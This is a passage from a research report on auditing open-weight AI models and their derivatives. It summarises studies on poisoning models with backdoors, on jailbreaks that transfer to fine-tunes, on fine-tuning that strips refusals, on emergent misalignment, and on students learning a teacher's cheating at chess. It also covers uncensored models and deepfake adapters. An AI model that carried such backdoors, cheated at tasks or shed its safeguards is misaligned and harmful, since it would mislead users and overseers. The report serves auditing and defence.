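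Almost all the models that MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish have at least 70 billion parameters. Few people have the hardware to fine-tune a model that large, so it can have very many hosted users but hardly any derivatives. An auditor who chose base models by their number of derivatives would leave it out. This is easy to correct, because hosted users are probably running the developer's own release, or something close to it, so one audit would cover them directly.

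Lambert and Brand find that the available data on use correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models, which appears in every measure they examine. It is less helpful for drawing up a list of models to audit, because the leaders differ:

| Measure | Leaders | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded derivatives on Hugging Face | Qwen 151,448, Google 82,506 | All years to mid-2026 |
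| New derivatives of leading language models | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | February 2026 |
| Downloads of a single model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion | January to July 2026 |
| Downloads of a language model family | Qwen 942 million, Llama 476 million | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, ten leading open models | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | January 2026 |

### What counts as one core

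Qwen looks like one entry on an audit list, but Alibaba has released more than 460 models under that name. An auditor could mean any of four things by auditing Qwen:

- a checkpoint, which is one particular set of weights, such as Qwen3-8B;
- a release, such as the 66 models of the Qwen3 series;
- the whole family, from the first Qwen model to the latest;
- Alibaba itself, including how it selects training data and tests its models.

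Most published counts are for families or companies, whereas most tests are of checkpoints. Testing Qwen3-8B reveals little about Qwen3-0.6B, except for flaws that come from their shared training. Auditing the models of the two developers that account for 234,000 derivatives could therefore mean testing hundreds of sets of weights.

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that Qwen's influence "did not concentrate on any single version". If its derivatives were spread evenly, each of the 460 or so Qwen models would have about 330. Downloads, at least, are far from even. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and their quantised variants had 32.9 million downloads. This was about a fifth of Qwen's total for the month, and as many as all the models of OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Testing those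 six would be a sensible start but would leave more than 450 Qwen models untested.

The choice of unit also changes comparisons between developers. In Hugging Face's August report, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta, but 4.7 times as many as Llama, Meta's best-known family. Those ratios imply that Meta has roughly 58,000 derivatives, of which only about 32,000 come from Llama. An audit of every Llama model but no other Meta model would therefore miss the bases of about 45% of Meta's derivatives.

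### Republishers as hubs

Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count, after Qwen and Google. The account mainly publishes other developers' models, either quantised or ready for fine-tuning. If the figure for Meta was calculated in the same way, Unsloth has between 58,000 and 82,506 derivatives.

A few hundred popular quantised models are enough to produce such a surprisingly large number, even though quantised models rarely have children. At the rate that Horwitz and colleagues found, about 740 of the quantised models in Wei and colleagues' graph would have children. One practical reason to build on a quantised copy is that training an adapter on it takes much less memory than training one on the original, so someone with a single graphics card may have no other choice.

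Unsloth complicates the counting. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the result has Unsloth's copy as its parent and Alibaba's original as its grandparent. It counts toward only Unsloth's total of direct children, but toward both developers' totals of all descendants, so adding the descendant totals for Qwen and Unsloth could count many models twice. A list of roots would leave out Unsloth, although thousands of developers may have got their weights from it. The two granite fine-tunes with children are in a similar position, but on a much smaller scale.

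Republishers also matter to people who only run models. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Those 54 may well have more users than most of the others, but anyone who picks one of the rest is running files that Alibaba did not make. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 16% for those using the standard software library for developers. Hugging Face wrote in March that such intermediaries "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

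Large companies republish too. NVIDIA and AMD each released more than 200 models in the same seven months, more than any other organisation, partly to show what their chips can do. According to The AI Wire, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters in that period were built on Chinese ones. An auditor who listed bases by the company named on the release would mistake some models for separate bases and test the same underlying weights several times.

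### How quickly the leaders change

In Lambert and Brand's data, European developers, mainly Mistral, supplied the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 but 4% by February 2026. Meta's share reached 44% in August 2024, soon after it released Llama 3.1, and then fell to 11%. Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69% over the same period. Much of that growth followed the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024.

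An audit of all of Meta's models in August 2024 would have covered the bases of 44% of that month's new derivatives. Eighteen months later, the same audit would have covered at most 11% of new derivatives, and probably less, because Meta had since released Llama 4, which the audit would not have included.

Putting "Qwen" on the list instead of particular models would only hide the problem, because each new release has weights that the previous audit did not examine. Qwen3 followed Qwen2.5 after seven months, Qwen3.5 came ten months later, and Qwen3.8-27B appeared six months after that. There is also little time to audit each model. Hugging Face cites research by Choksi and colleagues showing that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An audit that started on release day and took two months would often finish after most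 of the interest had passed.

However, the share of new derivatives exaggerates how fast the whole population changes, because old derivatives stay online. In 2026, Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, or around 70,000 a year, and already had more than 150,000. Llama's older models also remain in use. By March 2026 they had half as many cumulative downloads as Qwen's models, though Qwen had long since overtaken them as a base for new work.

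Hosted use can change much faster, because a customer can switch models by editing one line of code. Meta had 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none of its models was in the top ten. By contrast, an audit of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 could stay useful for years, since its weights do not change and its users seem slow to replace it.

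## Identifying the risks that pass from parent to derivative

Even if most models in use descend from a few bases, auditing those bases reveals little about the rest unless faults pass from parent to derivative. Experiments show that backdoors can survive later training and that attacks developed on a base model often work on its fine-tunes, but flaws in model files seldom come from the parent. Some traits also pass between models with no link in the lineage graph, when a developer trains one on text generated by the other.

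### A test for inheritance

A fault found in both a parent and its derivative may not be inherited, because unrelated models often share faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Overlapping training data may be one reason.

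A fault therefore counts as inherited if the same test finds it in both parent and derivative, and finds it more often in the derivatives of faulty parents than in comparable models from other families. Suppose a base model leaks private data under some test, and so do 60 of its 100 derivatives. If 55 of 100 comparable models from other families also leak data, descent explains only about five percentage points of the derivatives' 60% leak rate. If only five of those 100 models leak data, descent explains about 55 points.

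The result depends on which unrelated models the auditor picks for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that claims that AI models agree too much similarly depend on the assumed baseline and on the models and questions included. An auditor should choose comparison models of similar size, age and purpose before running the test. Testing derivatives of sound parents also helps, because fine-tuning can create a fault by itself. The cleanest experiment is to fine-tune a faulty parent and a sound one on the same data.

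Flaws in model files seem to be more common among derivatives of flawed models than among models overall. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. Of these, 136 had a total of 419 recorded derivatives. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, 57 had a flagged parent. If those 57 are among the 419 derivatives, about 14% of the derivatives of flagged models were flagged themselves. The database covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the overall rate was about 1.2%. On that assumption, derivatives of flagged models were roughly eleven times as likely to be flagged as models overall.

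Yet 98.5% of the flagged models that named a parent had an unflagged parent, so auditing the parents would have missed nearly all of them. These flaws are often in the file format, not the weights. Whoever saves a derivative chooses its format and can therefore remove or introduce a flaw.

### Behaviour planted in training data

Someone who gets documents into a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish when the backdoor's trigger appeared and normal text otherwise, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Training on a large amount of clean text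 therefore doesn't protect a large base model.

In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the earlier data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 training steps, so a short trial of clean training is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

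Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent typed the command in at least one run.

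In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The final rate was 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Models trained without the poisoned documents never produced the command, so the backdoor came from the earlier stage.

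*MetaBackdoor* (2026) is closer to the case of a stranger fine-tuning a public model. It planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who checked only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor.

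The 40% and 92.7% figures are not comparable, because one allows 32 attempts and the backdoors differ. Together they show that clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but they do not measure how many public models have one.

### Attacks that also work on fine-tunes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. An attacker usually cannot examine a company's private fine-tune, but can practise on the public model it was built from. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Jailbreaks developed on a fine-tune's own parent worked significantly better than those developed on unrelated models. Because the unrelated models serve as a control, this is direct evidence that fine-tunes inherit vulnerabilities from their parents.

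Tan and colleagues could also use a parent's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would work on its fine-tunes. An auditor with access to only the parent might use such predictions to decide which weaknesses to report first.

*AnchorRep* (2026) reports that jailbreaks carry over more often within families than between them. Jailbreaks developed on Mistral worked 72% of the time on NeuralChat, which Intel built on a Mistral model, but those developed on NeuralChat worked only 25% of the time on Mistral. But jailbreaks do not always carry over better from parent to child. Those developed on Starling worked 73% of the time on OpenChat, the model Starling's developers started from.

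Within families, jailbreaks also transferred more between models with more similar internal activity, with a correlation of 0.91. This probably overstates the connection because of how the researchers chose the models. They counted two models as part of the Llama family because their internal activity was similar, although neither descends from Llama, and they excluded another because jailbreaks transferred unevenly to and from it. The two added models do show that a model can resemble a family it does not come from.

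Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in general, in which case an attacker may not need a jailbreak at all.

### Dangerous knowledge

Most of a language model's knowledge of biology or computer security comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast collection of text. Later safety training teaches it to refuse some questions but does not necessarily erase the answers. A fine-tuned model starts with the same knowledge, and a short period of training on data such as customer-service conversations is unlikely to remove much of it.

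The evidence for this is indirect and comes from ordinary benchmarks. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, collected the results of 2,934 Hugging Face models on about 21,000 questions. One of their methods predicts a model's score by averaging the results of its recorded parents and children. Its predictions tracked actual scores more closely than those of a method based on the model's architecture, size and type. For 200 varied test models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.523 for the first method and 0.256 for the second.

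Tamura and colleagues conclude that specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent's level while the ability to follow instructions changes more. Their evidence for that contrast is thin:

| Skill | Correlation, 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation, 200 varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reasoning | 0.612 | 0.379 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.433 | 0.480 |
| Following instructions | 0.175 | 0.373 |

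With only 18 models, differences as large as those in the first column could arise by chance. In the larger test, reasoning was no more predictable than instruction following, and science was only somewhat more predictable.

Correlation is also the wrong measure for a safety decision. If fine-tuning halved every model's science score, the scores of parents and derivatives could still correlate perfectly. Someone who wants to know whether a derivative could help make a biological weapon needs to know the derivative's own level of skill, which fine-tuning could also raise if its data covered the subject.

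Tamura and colleagues' best method combined lineage with patterns in how other models answered the same questions. It worked well for new derivatives that had answered as few as ten questions, so a quick check of a derivative may add a lot to what an auditor already knows about its parent.

### Memorised personal data

Language models can store passages from their training data almost word for word, including names, addresses and private messages. A derivative starts with whatever its parent memorised. Quantising a model involves no new training, so it should leave most of the memorised text in place, while long fine-tuning may overwrite some of it.

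The closest experimental support comes from the poisoning studies, in which models learned a pattern from a few hundred documents and kept it through a lot of clean training. But that pattern appeared hundreds of times, whereas a person's address may appear in the training data only once. Details that appear on many web pages should therefore be the most likely to pass to derivatives.

In a direct test, researchers would add invented personal records to a small model's training data, some once and others many times. They would then fine-tune the model and prompt both the original and fine-tuned versions for the records. Because the people are invented, no unrelated model could have been trained on their records, so the test would not need a large control group.

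### Bias and political slant

Bias is the hardest of these risks to trace to a parent. Suppose a base model and its fine-tunes tend to associate nursing with women. Models from other families were trained on much of the same web text and may well make the same association. An audit of the base model would correctly warn its derivatives' users about the bias, but an audit of any other model might do the same.

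Political slant may differ more between families, because it depends partly on the examples and ratings that each developer uses after pretraining. Behavior learned at that stage is also the easiest for a fine-tuner to change, on purpose or by accident. An auditor could ask a base model, its derivatives and a control group the same contested questions, and compare the direction of their slant as well as the amount, since two models can be equally slanted in opposite directions.

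The best-controlled experiments on how preferences spread concern a different route, in which one model learns them from data that another produced.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but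 not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

#### Why a shared base matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model with the same base can imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it also picks up the love of cats. In a student with a different base, the shift that best fits the numbers may be unrelated to cats.

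In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much each kind of shared ancestry contributes. They used small Pythia models, which exist in versions that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Each student learned from numbers written by a teacher with a favourite animal, and its control learned from numbers written by a model without one. The researchers measured how much more probability each student gave to the teacher's animal than its control did.

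| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

A shared base thus makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary, although Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested it was. The few big gains between different Pythia models deserve some caution, since the strongest often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

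In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

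#### Training choices that strengthen it

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on training with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. Feng and colleagues' results contradict this, although they confirm that adapters make a big difference. After training on about 26,000 number sequences, a student named cats 3% of the time if all its weights could change and 87% of the time if it used the smallest adapter. With 500,000 sequences, both methods produced strong transfer. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without adapters.

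Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change, and that a small adapter tends to learn simple changes because it has little capacity to memorise individual examples. This matters for open-weight models because adapters are the most common type of derivative in Wei and colleagues' lineage graph.

The advantage of a shared base can disappear if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had more effect than one with the student's own base. Some of this transfer was not well hidden, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to animal words, and ignoring those words during training sharply reduced the effect. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model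 can read all its probabilities, so far more people can train a student this way than with a closed model.

#### From favourite animals to harmful behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits. As a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, the teacher in one experiment answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such questions and on none of the others. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

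In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess program that players can beat only by cheating. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from other teachers did so in at most 7.3%.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When students learned from ordinary text instead, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many sequences and never exceeded 17%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how often it happens in practice. Real training datasets are larger and more varied, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

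The same team also trained a teacher to count letters. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron and trained on the answers of a letter-counting Qwen teacher scored about the same as its control (9.5% against 9.3%). The Nemotron student could learn to count letters when trained on the task itself, so the difference in base models is the likely reason the skill didn't transfer.

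#### Relatives with no recorded link

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Llama model, and the fine-tuned model picks up a hidden fault. Another developer then fine-tunes the original Llama model on text generated by the faulty model. In the lineage graph, the two fine-tuned models are siblings with no link between them. An audit of the original Llama model would not find the fault, and a search through the faulty model's descendants would not find its sibling. Comparing weights would show that the two models share a base, but not that one was trained on the other's output.

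Anyone tracing a fault should therefore also look for models trained on the faulty model's outputs, beginning with those that have the same base. Some of these will have no declared parent, so the search has to include relatives found by comparing weights. It should then cover models with other bases, especially those trained on the faulty model's output probabilities. Reading the training data may not reveal the fault, since number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats look the same to a human reader as those from a teacher without one.

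Traits can also appear in a different kind of output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's text. The generator then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, though favourite colours and styles did not carry over. An audit of the student's written answers would not have covered this. Amjith and colleagues also developed a method that identified nearly every student's hidden trait from its weights alone, which could help auditors who don't know what to look for.

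### Similar metadata and similar behaviour

Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance among fine-tunes by comparing the words in their metadata, giving more weight to rare words. Relatives were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, which one would not expect if each child kept its parent's description with a few random changes.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes many descriptions in the same direction. Derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parents and to list fewer languages, usually including English. About 30% have a model card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two people who use the same training software can therefore publish almost identical metadata for models that behave very differently, such as a medical assistant and a model trained to ignore safety rules.

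If behaviour followed the same pattern, auditors would learn more about a fine-tune from its siblings than from its parent, because the siblings would share changes that the parent lacked. Auditors could easily check this by running the same behavioural tests on a parent and a dozen of its children.

Metadata are more useful for deciding which tests apply to a derivative. In 23% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child's listed task differed from the parent's. If a developer turns a chatbot into a classifier that sorts reviews, a test of whether it refuses harmful requests no longer applies, though the classifier may still contain its parent's backdoor.

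### Why an audit can miss an inherited fault

A derivative can inherit a fault that an audit of its parent missed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The model learned that format in the first stage of clean training, and the backdoor's success rate jumped. Auditors who tested the base model would have seen much less of the problem than users of its derivatives.

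Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Even at 0.06%, an auditor would need about 1,700 attempts to expect to see the command once.

A test can also miss inherited traits if it uses the wrong questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models replied "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can change related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a test for one trait may miss part of the effect. Refusals may also hide a model's dangerous knowledge until someone fine-tunes them away.

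These misses matter more when only the base is audited. If a test has a 10% chance of finding a backdoor, testing only the base leaves a 90% chance of missing it in the whole family. Testing ten derivatives that all have the backdoor would find it at least once in 65% of cases if the results were independent. They would not be fully independent, because the same test would often fail for the same reason. But later training can make a fault easier to see, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

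| Risk | How well it persists | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors | Often survive clean training, with success rates from about 2% to 93% depending on the trigger, model and measure | Strong that they can persist, but from deliberately poisoned models |
| Jailbreaks developed on the parent | Work better on its fine-tunes than jailbreaks from unrelated models | Good, with unrelated models as controls |
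| Dangerous knowledge | Probably high unless fine-tuning is extensive | Indirect, from scores on ordinary benchmarks |
| Memorised personal data | Probably highest for details repeated often in the training data | Weak, mainly an argument from how models learn |
| Bias and political slant | Uncertain, and easy for fine-tuning to change | Weak, because unrelated models may share the same biases |
| Traits passed on through generated text | Strong if teacher and student have the same base, and usually weak otherwise | Strong for simple preferences, limited for harmful behaviour |
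| Flaws in model files | Low, at about 14% of the derivatives of flagged models | A large survey, but the 14% assumes that two of its counts overlap |

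## Finding the risks that derivatives add

A base model can pass every test and still have dangerous derivatives. Some developers remove its refusals on purpose, some weaken them by accident while teaching it something harmless, and some give it a new ability.

These are all added risks, but a modification may either unlock a hazard already in the parent model or create a new one. A chat model may be able to write malware but refuse to until someone trains the refusal away. If someone trains an image generator to reproduce a neighbour's face, the hazard comes from the photographs used in that training. An auditor who modifies the parent before testing it has a fair chance of finding the hazards that others could unlock, but cannot test for a face that was never in the parent's training data.

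### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even when the developer doesn't intend it to. Developers usually add refusal training late in a model's training, and further training on almost any subject can partly undo it. As few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites Qi and colleagues and three later studies. Screening the training data for toxic content does not help, because these examples contain none. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which harmless examples degraded safety when the model represented them similarly to harmful ones. Two developers could therefore fine-tune the same base on equally harmless data and get different results.

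*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly disabled the safeguard and made the model's knowledge of hazardous biology accessible again. The model would have done well in an audit before the fine-tuning.

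Results for real derivatives are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the general models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the effect in MedGemma depended on the model's size. Medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit overall. The paper attributes the declines in safety to training on clinical questions, which rewards a model for complying and may make it less likely to refuse. UltraMedical shows that such declines are avoidable. Since fine-tuning can raise or lower safety, an auditor cannot estimate a derivative's score by subtracting a standard amount from its parent's.

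Developers may not notice the damage if they check only the quality of a model's output. In the image generators that *SPQR* (2025) tested, benign fine-tuning often brought back harmful output, while the quality of the images and how closely they matched the prompt stayed the same or improved.

An auditor could fine-tune the base on harmless data and test the result, but one attempt is weak evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, concludes that a robust estimate requires several rounds of fine-tuning and testing with varied settings. If, for example, one in five ordinary ways of fine-tuning a model badly weakened its refusals, a single trial would miss the problem 80% of the time, and an auditor would need 14 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least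 once.

Auditors who test existing derivatives don't have to guess what developers will do, but their results depend on which derivatives they choose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small language models and selected typically three or four per base model, partly by the quality of their documentation. The selection includes coding assistants, models that screen for harmful requests, and models whose makers removed the refusals. This variety is useful for testing a repair method, but to estimate an average over all 2,700, an auditor would need a random sample, including the many models with poor documentation.

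### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to misbehave in one narrow task makes it misbehave in others. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

A misaligned model may give dangerous advice to a person who asked an innocent question, whereas a model with weakened refusals gives harmful help only when someone asks for it. An auditor who tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests could miss the misalignment, so the tests should include ordinary questions about health, money or relationships.

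The finding also limits how much an auditor can rely on a derivative's stated purpose. A coding model that still writes free text needs tests on subjects other than code, because its narrow task does not predict where misbehaviour will appear.

Betley and colleagues chose training data with a deliberate flaw, so their experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how many public fine-tunes have it. A developer could produce it by accident, for example by fine-tuning on a large collection of code that nobody had checked for security holes. Auditing the parent would not reveal the problem, because the parent was not trained on that code.

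### Merges

A merged model can inherit a fault from any of its parents. In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods can pass on a parent's misalignment along with its skills.

How often a merged model will refuse is hard to predict from its parents. If a parent without refusals makes up 30% of a merge, the merge contains 30% of the weight change that removed them, but its refusal rate need not fall in proportion. The merge might refuse almost as often as its safe parents or hardly at all, depending on how large a weight change it takes to make the model comply.

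Two parent models could also pass their own audits and produce a merge that fails. One fine-tune might contain extensive knowledge of pathogens but pass because it reliably refuses to discuss them. Another might answer every question but pass because it contains little knowledge of biology. A merge of the two might have the first model's knowledge and the second's compliance.

An auditor also could not test all the merges in advance. Twenty popular fine-tunes of one base can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination can be merged in different proportions. It is more practical to test the published merges that attract users.

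### Quantised copies

Quantising rounds a model's weights without further training, so most answers should stay the same. A refusal could still change to compliance if the original model was only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. An auditor can check for this by giving the original and the quantised copy the same prompts and counting the changes in each direction. Comparing only the overall refusal rates could miss many changes, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

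Small changes take many prompts to detect. If the original refuses 95% of harmful requests and the copy 93%, an auditor would need about 2,200 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that each model gets a separate set of prompts. Using the same set for both usually takes fewer.

Quantising is the easiest modification to test before the base model's release. Most people use a few standard formats and levels of precision, and an auditor can make quantised copies in these with little compute. Each level of precision needs its own test, since a four-bit copy loses more detail than an eight-bit one.

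### Adapters that add a person's likeness

Deepfake adapters are the clearest example of a created hazard. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by the end of 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% of them were adapters, which people can train on an ordinary home computer.

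Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 derivatives of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and identified 2,083 that depict real people. Of these, 96% depict women. Many of the people depicted are not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. None of the model cards that the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent. Tags and descriptions suggest that many of these derivatives were for making sexual images, although the hosting sites' rules forbid or discourage this.

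An audit of Stable Diffusion or Flux would have found none of these adapters. It could have shown that anyone with a few photographs can adapt the model to depict a particular person. But this is true of any good image generator with public weights, so it would not help an auditor decide which derivatives to worry about.

The choice of base model affects how much abuse follows. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. In December, 44.3% of the Flux adapters in the study's Civitai sample depicted real people.

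Ranking derivatives by popularity would also work badly here. The 34,439 models averaged about 430 downloads each, so a cut-off of 1,000 downloads would exclude more than half of them, yet a single download is enough to make an unlimited number of images of one person.

#### Where the models go after a ban

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organised to archive more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

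*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models across eight sites that were advertised for purposes at least one major site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual content. The total counts each version and each copy separately. About 41% of the models had copies on other sites, and 12% remained available after a ban on the site that first hosted them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models shared on the message board 4chan to make fake nude images. Nearly all the links led to one archive, where 63% of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once.

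Only 621 of the models that Wang and colleagues found, or 2.6%, were on Hugging Face. A lineage graph built from Hugging Face's records would miss nearly all of them, even if every uploader there had named the right parent, so an auditor of image models has to look at other sites too.

### Models published with their safeguards removed

Some developers remove a language model's refusals and publish the result, usually calling it "uncensored". The security firm 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted the uncensored repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026:

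| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Data sets for removing safeguards | 178 |

GPT-5 sorted the repositories into these types, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement, so the counts are approximate. The counts also do not show how compression affects safety, because the models had lost their safeguards before compression.

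*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including merges and compressed copies. The table's total for originals, copies and merges is similar, at 12,182, but the two studies measure different things. Lin and colleagues used a broader definition, which included any language model without proper safeguards, even if it had never had any. Their most popular example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, is itself a base model, so a core-only audit would have caught it directly. Only models that lost their safeguards after release count as added risk.

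Models labeled "uncensored" do not always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of them. An auditor who wants to estimate harm should therefore test these models rather than assume they answer everything.

#### Which parents they come from

Most uncensored models descend from a few families. Based on 10a Labs' figures, Qwen and Llama each account for about 30%, Gemma for 10% and Mistral for 9%. These shares follow the popularity of the base models. Models of Chinese origin accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed at around half.

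Nearly four-fifths of the uncensored models therefore come from four families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Even with this concentration, an audit of only the official chat models could detect almost none of the risk, because ordinary tests would measure how those models behave with their developers' refusals in place, rather than how they behave once the refusals are removed.

#### How people use them

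10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools, which both defenders and attackers use, made up 16%.

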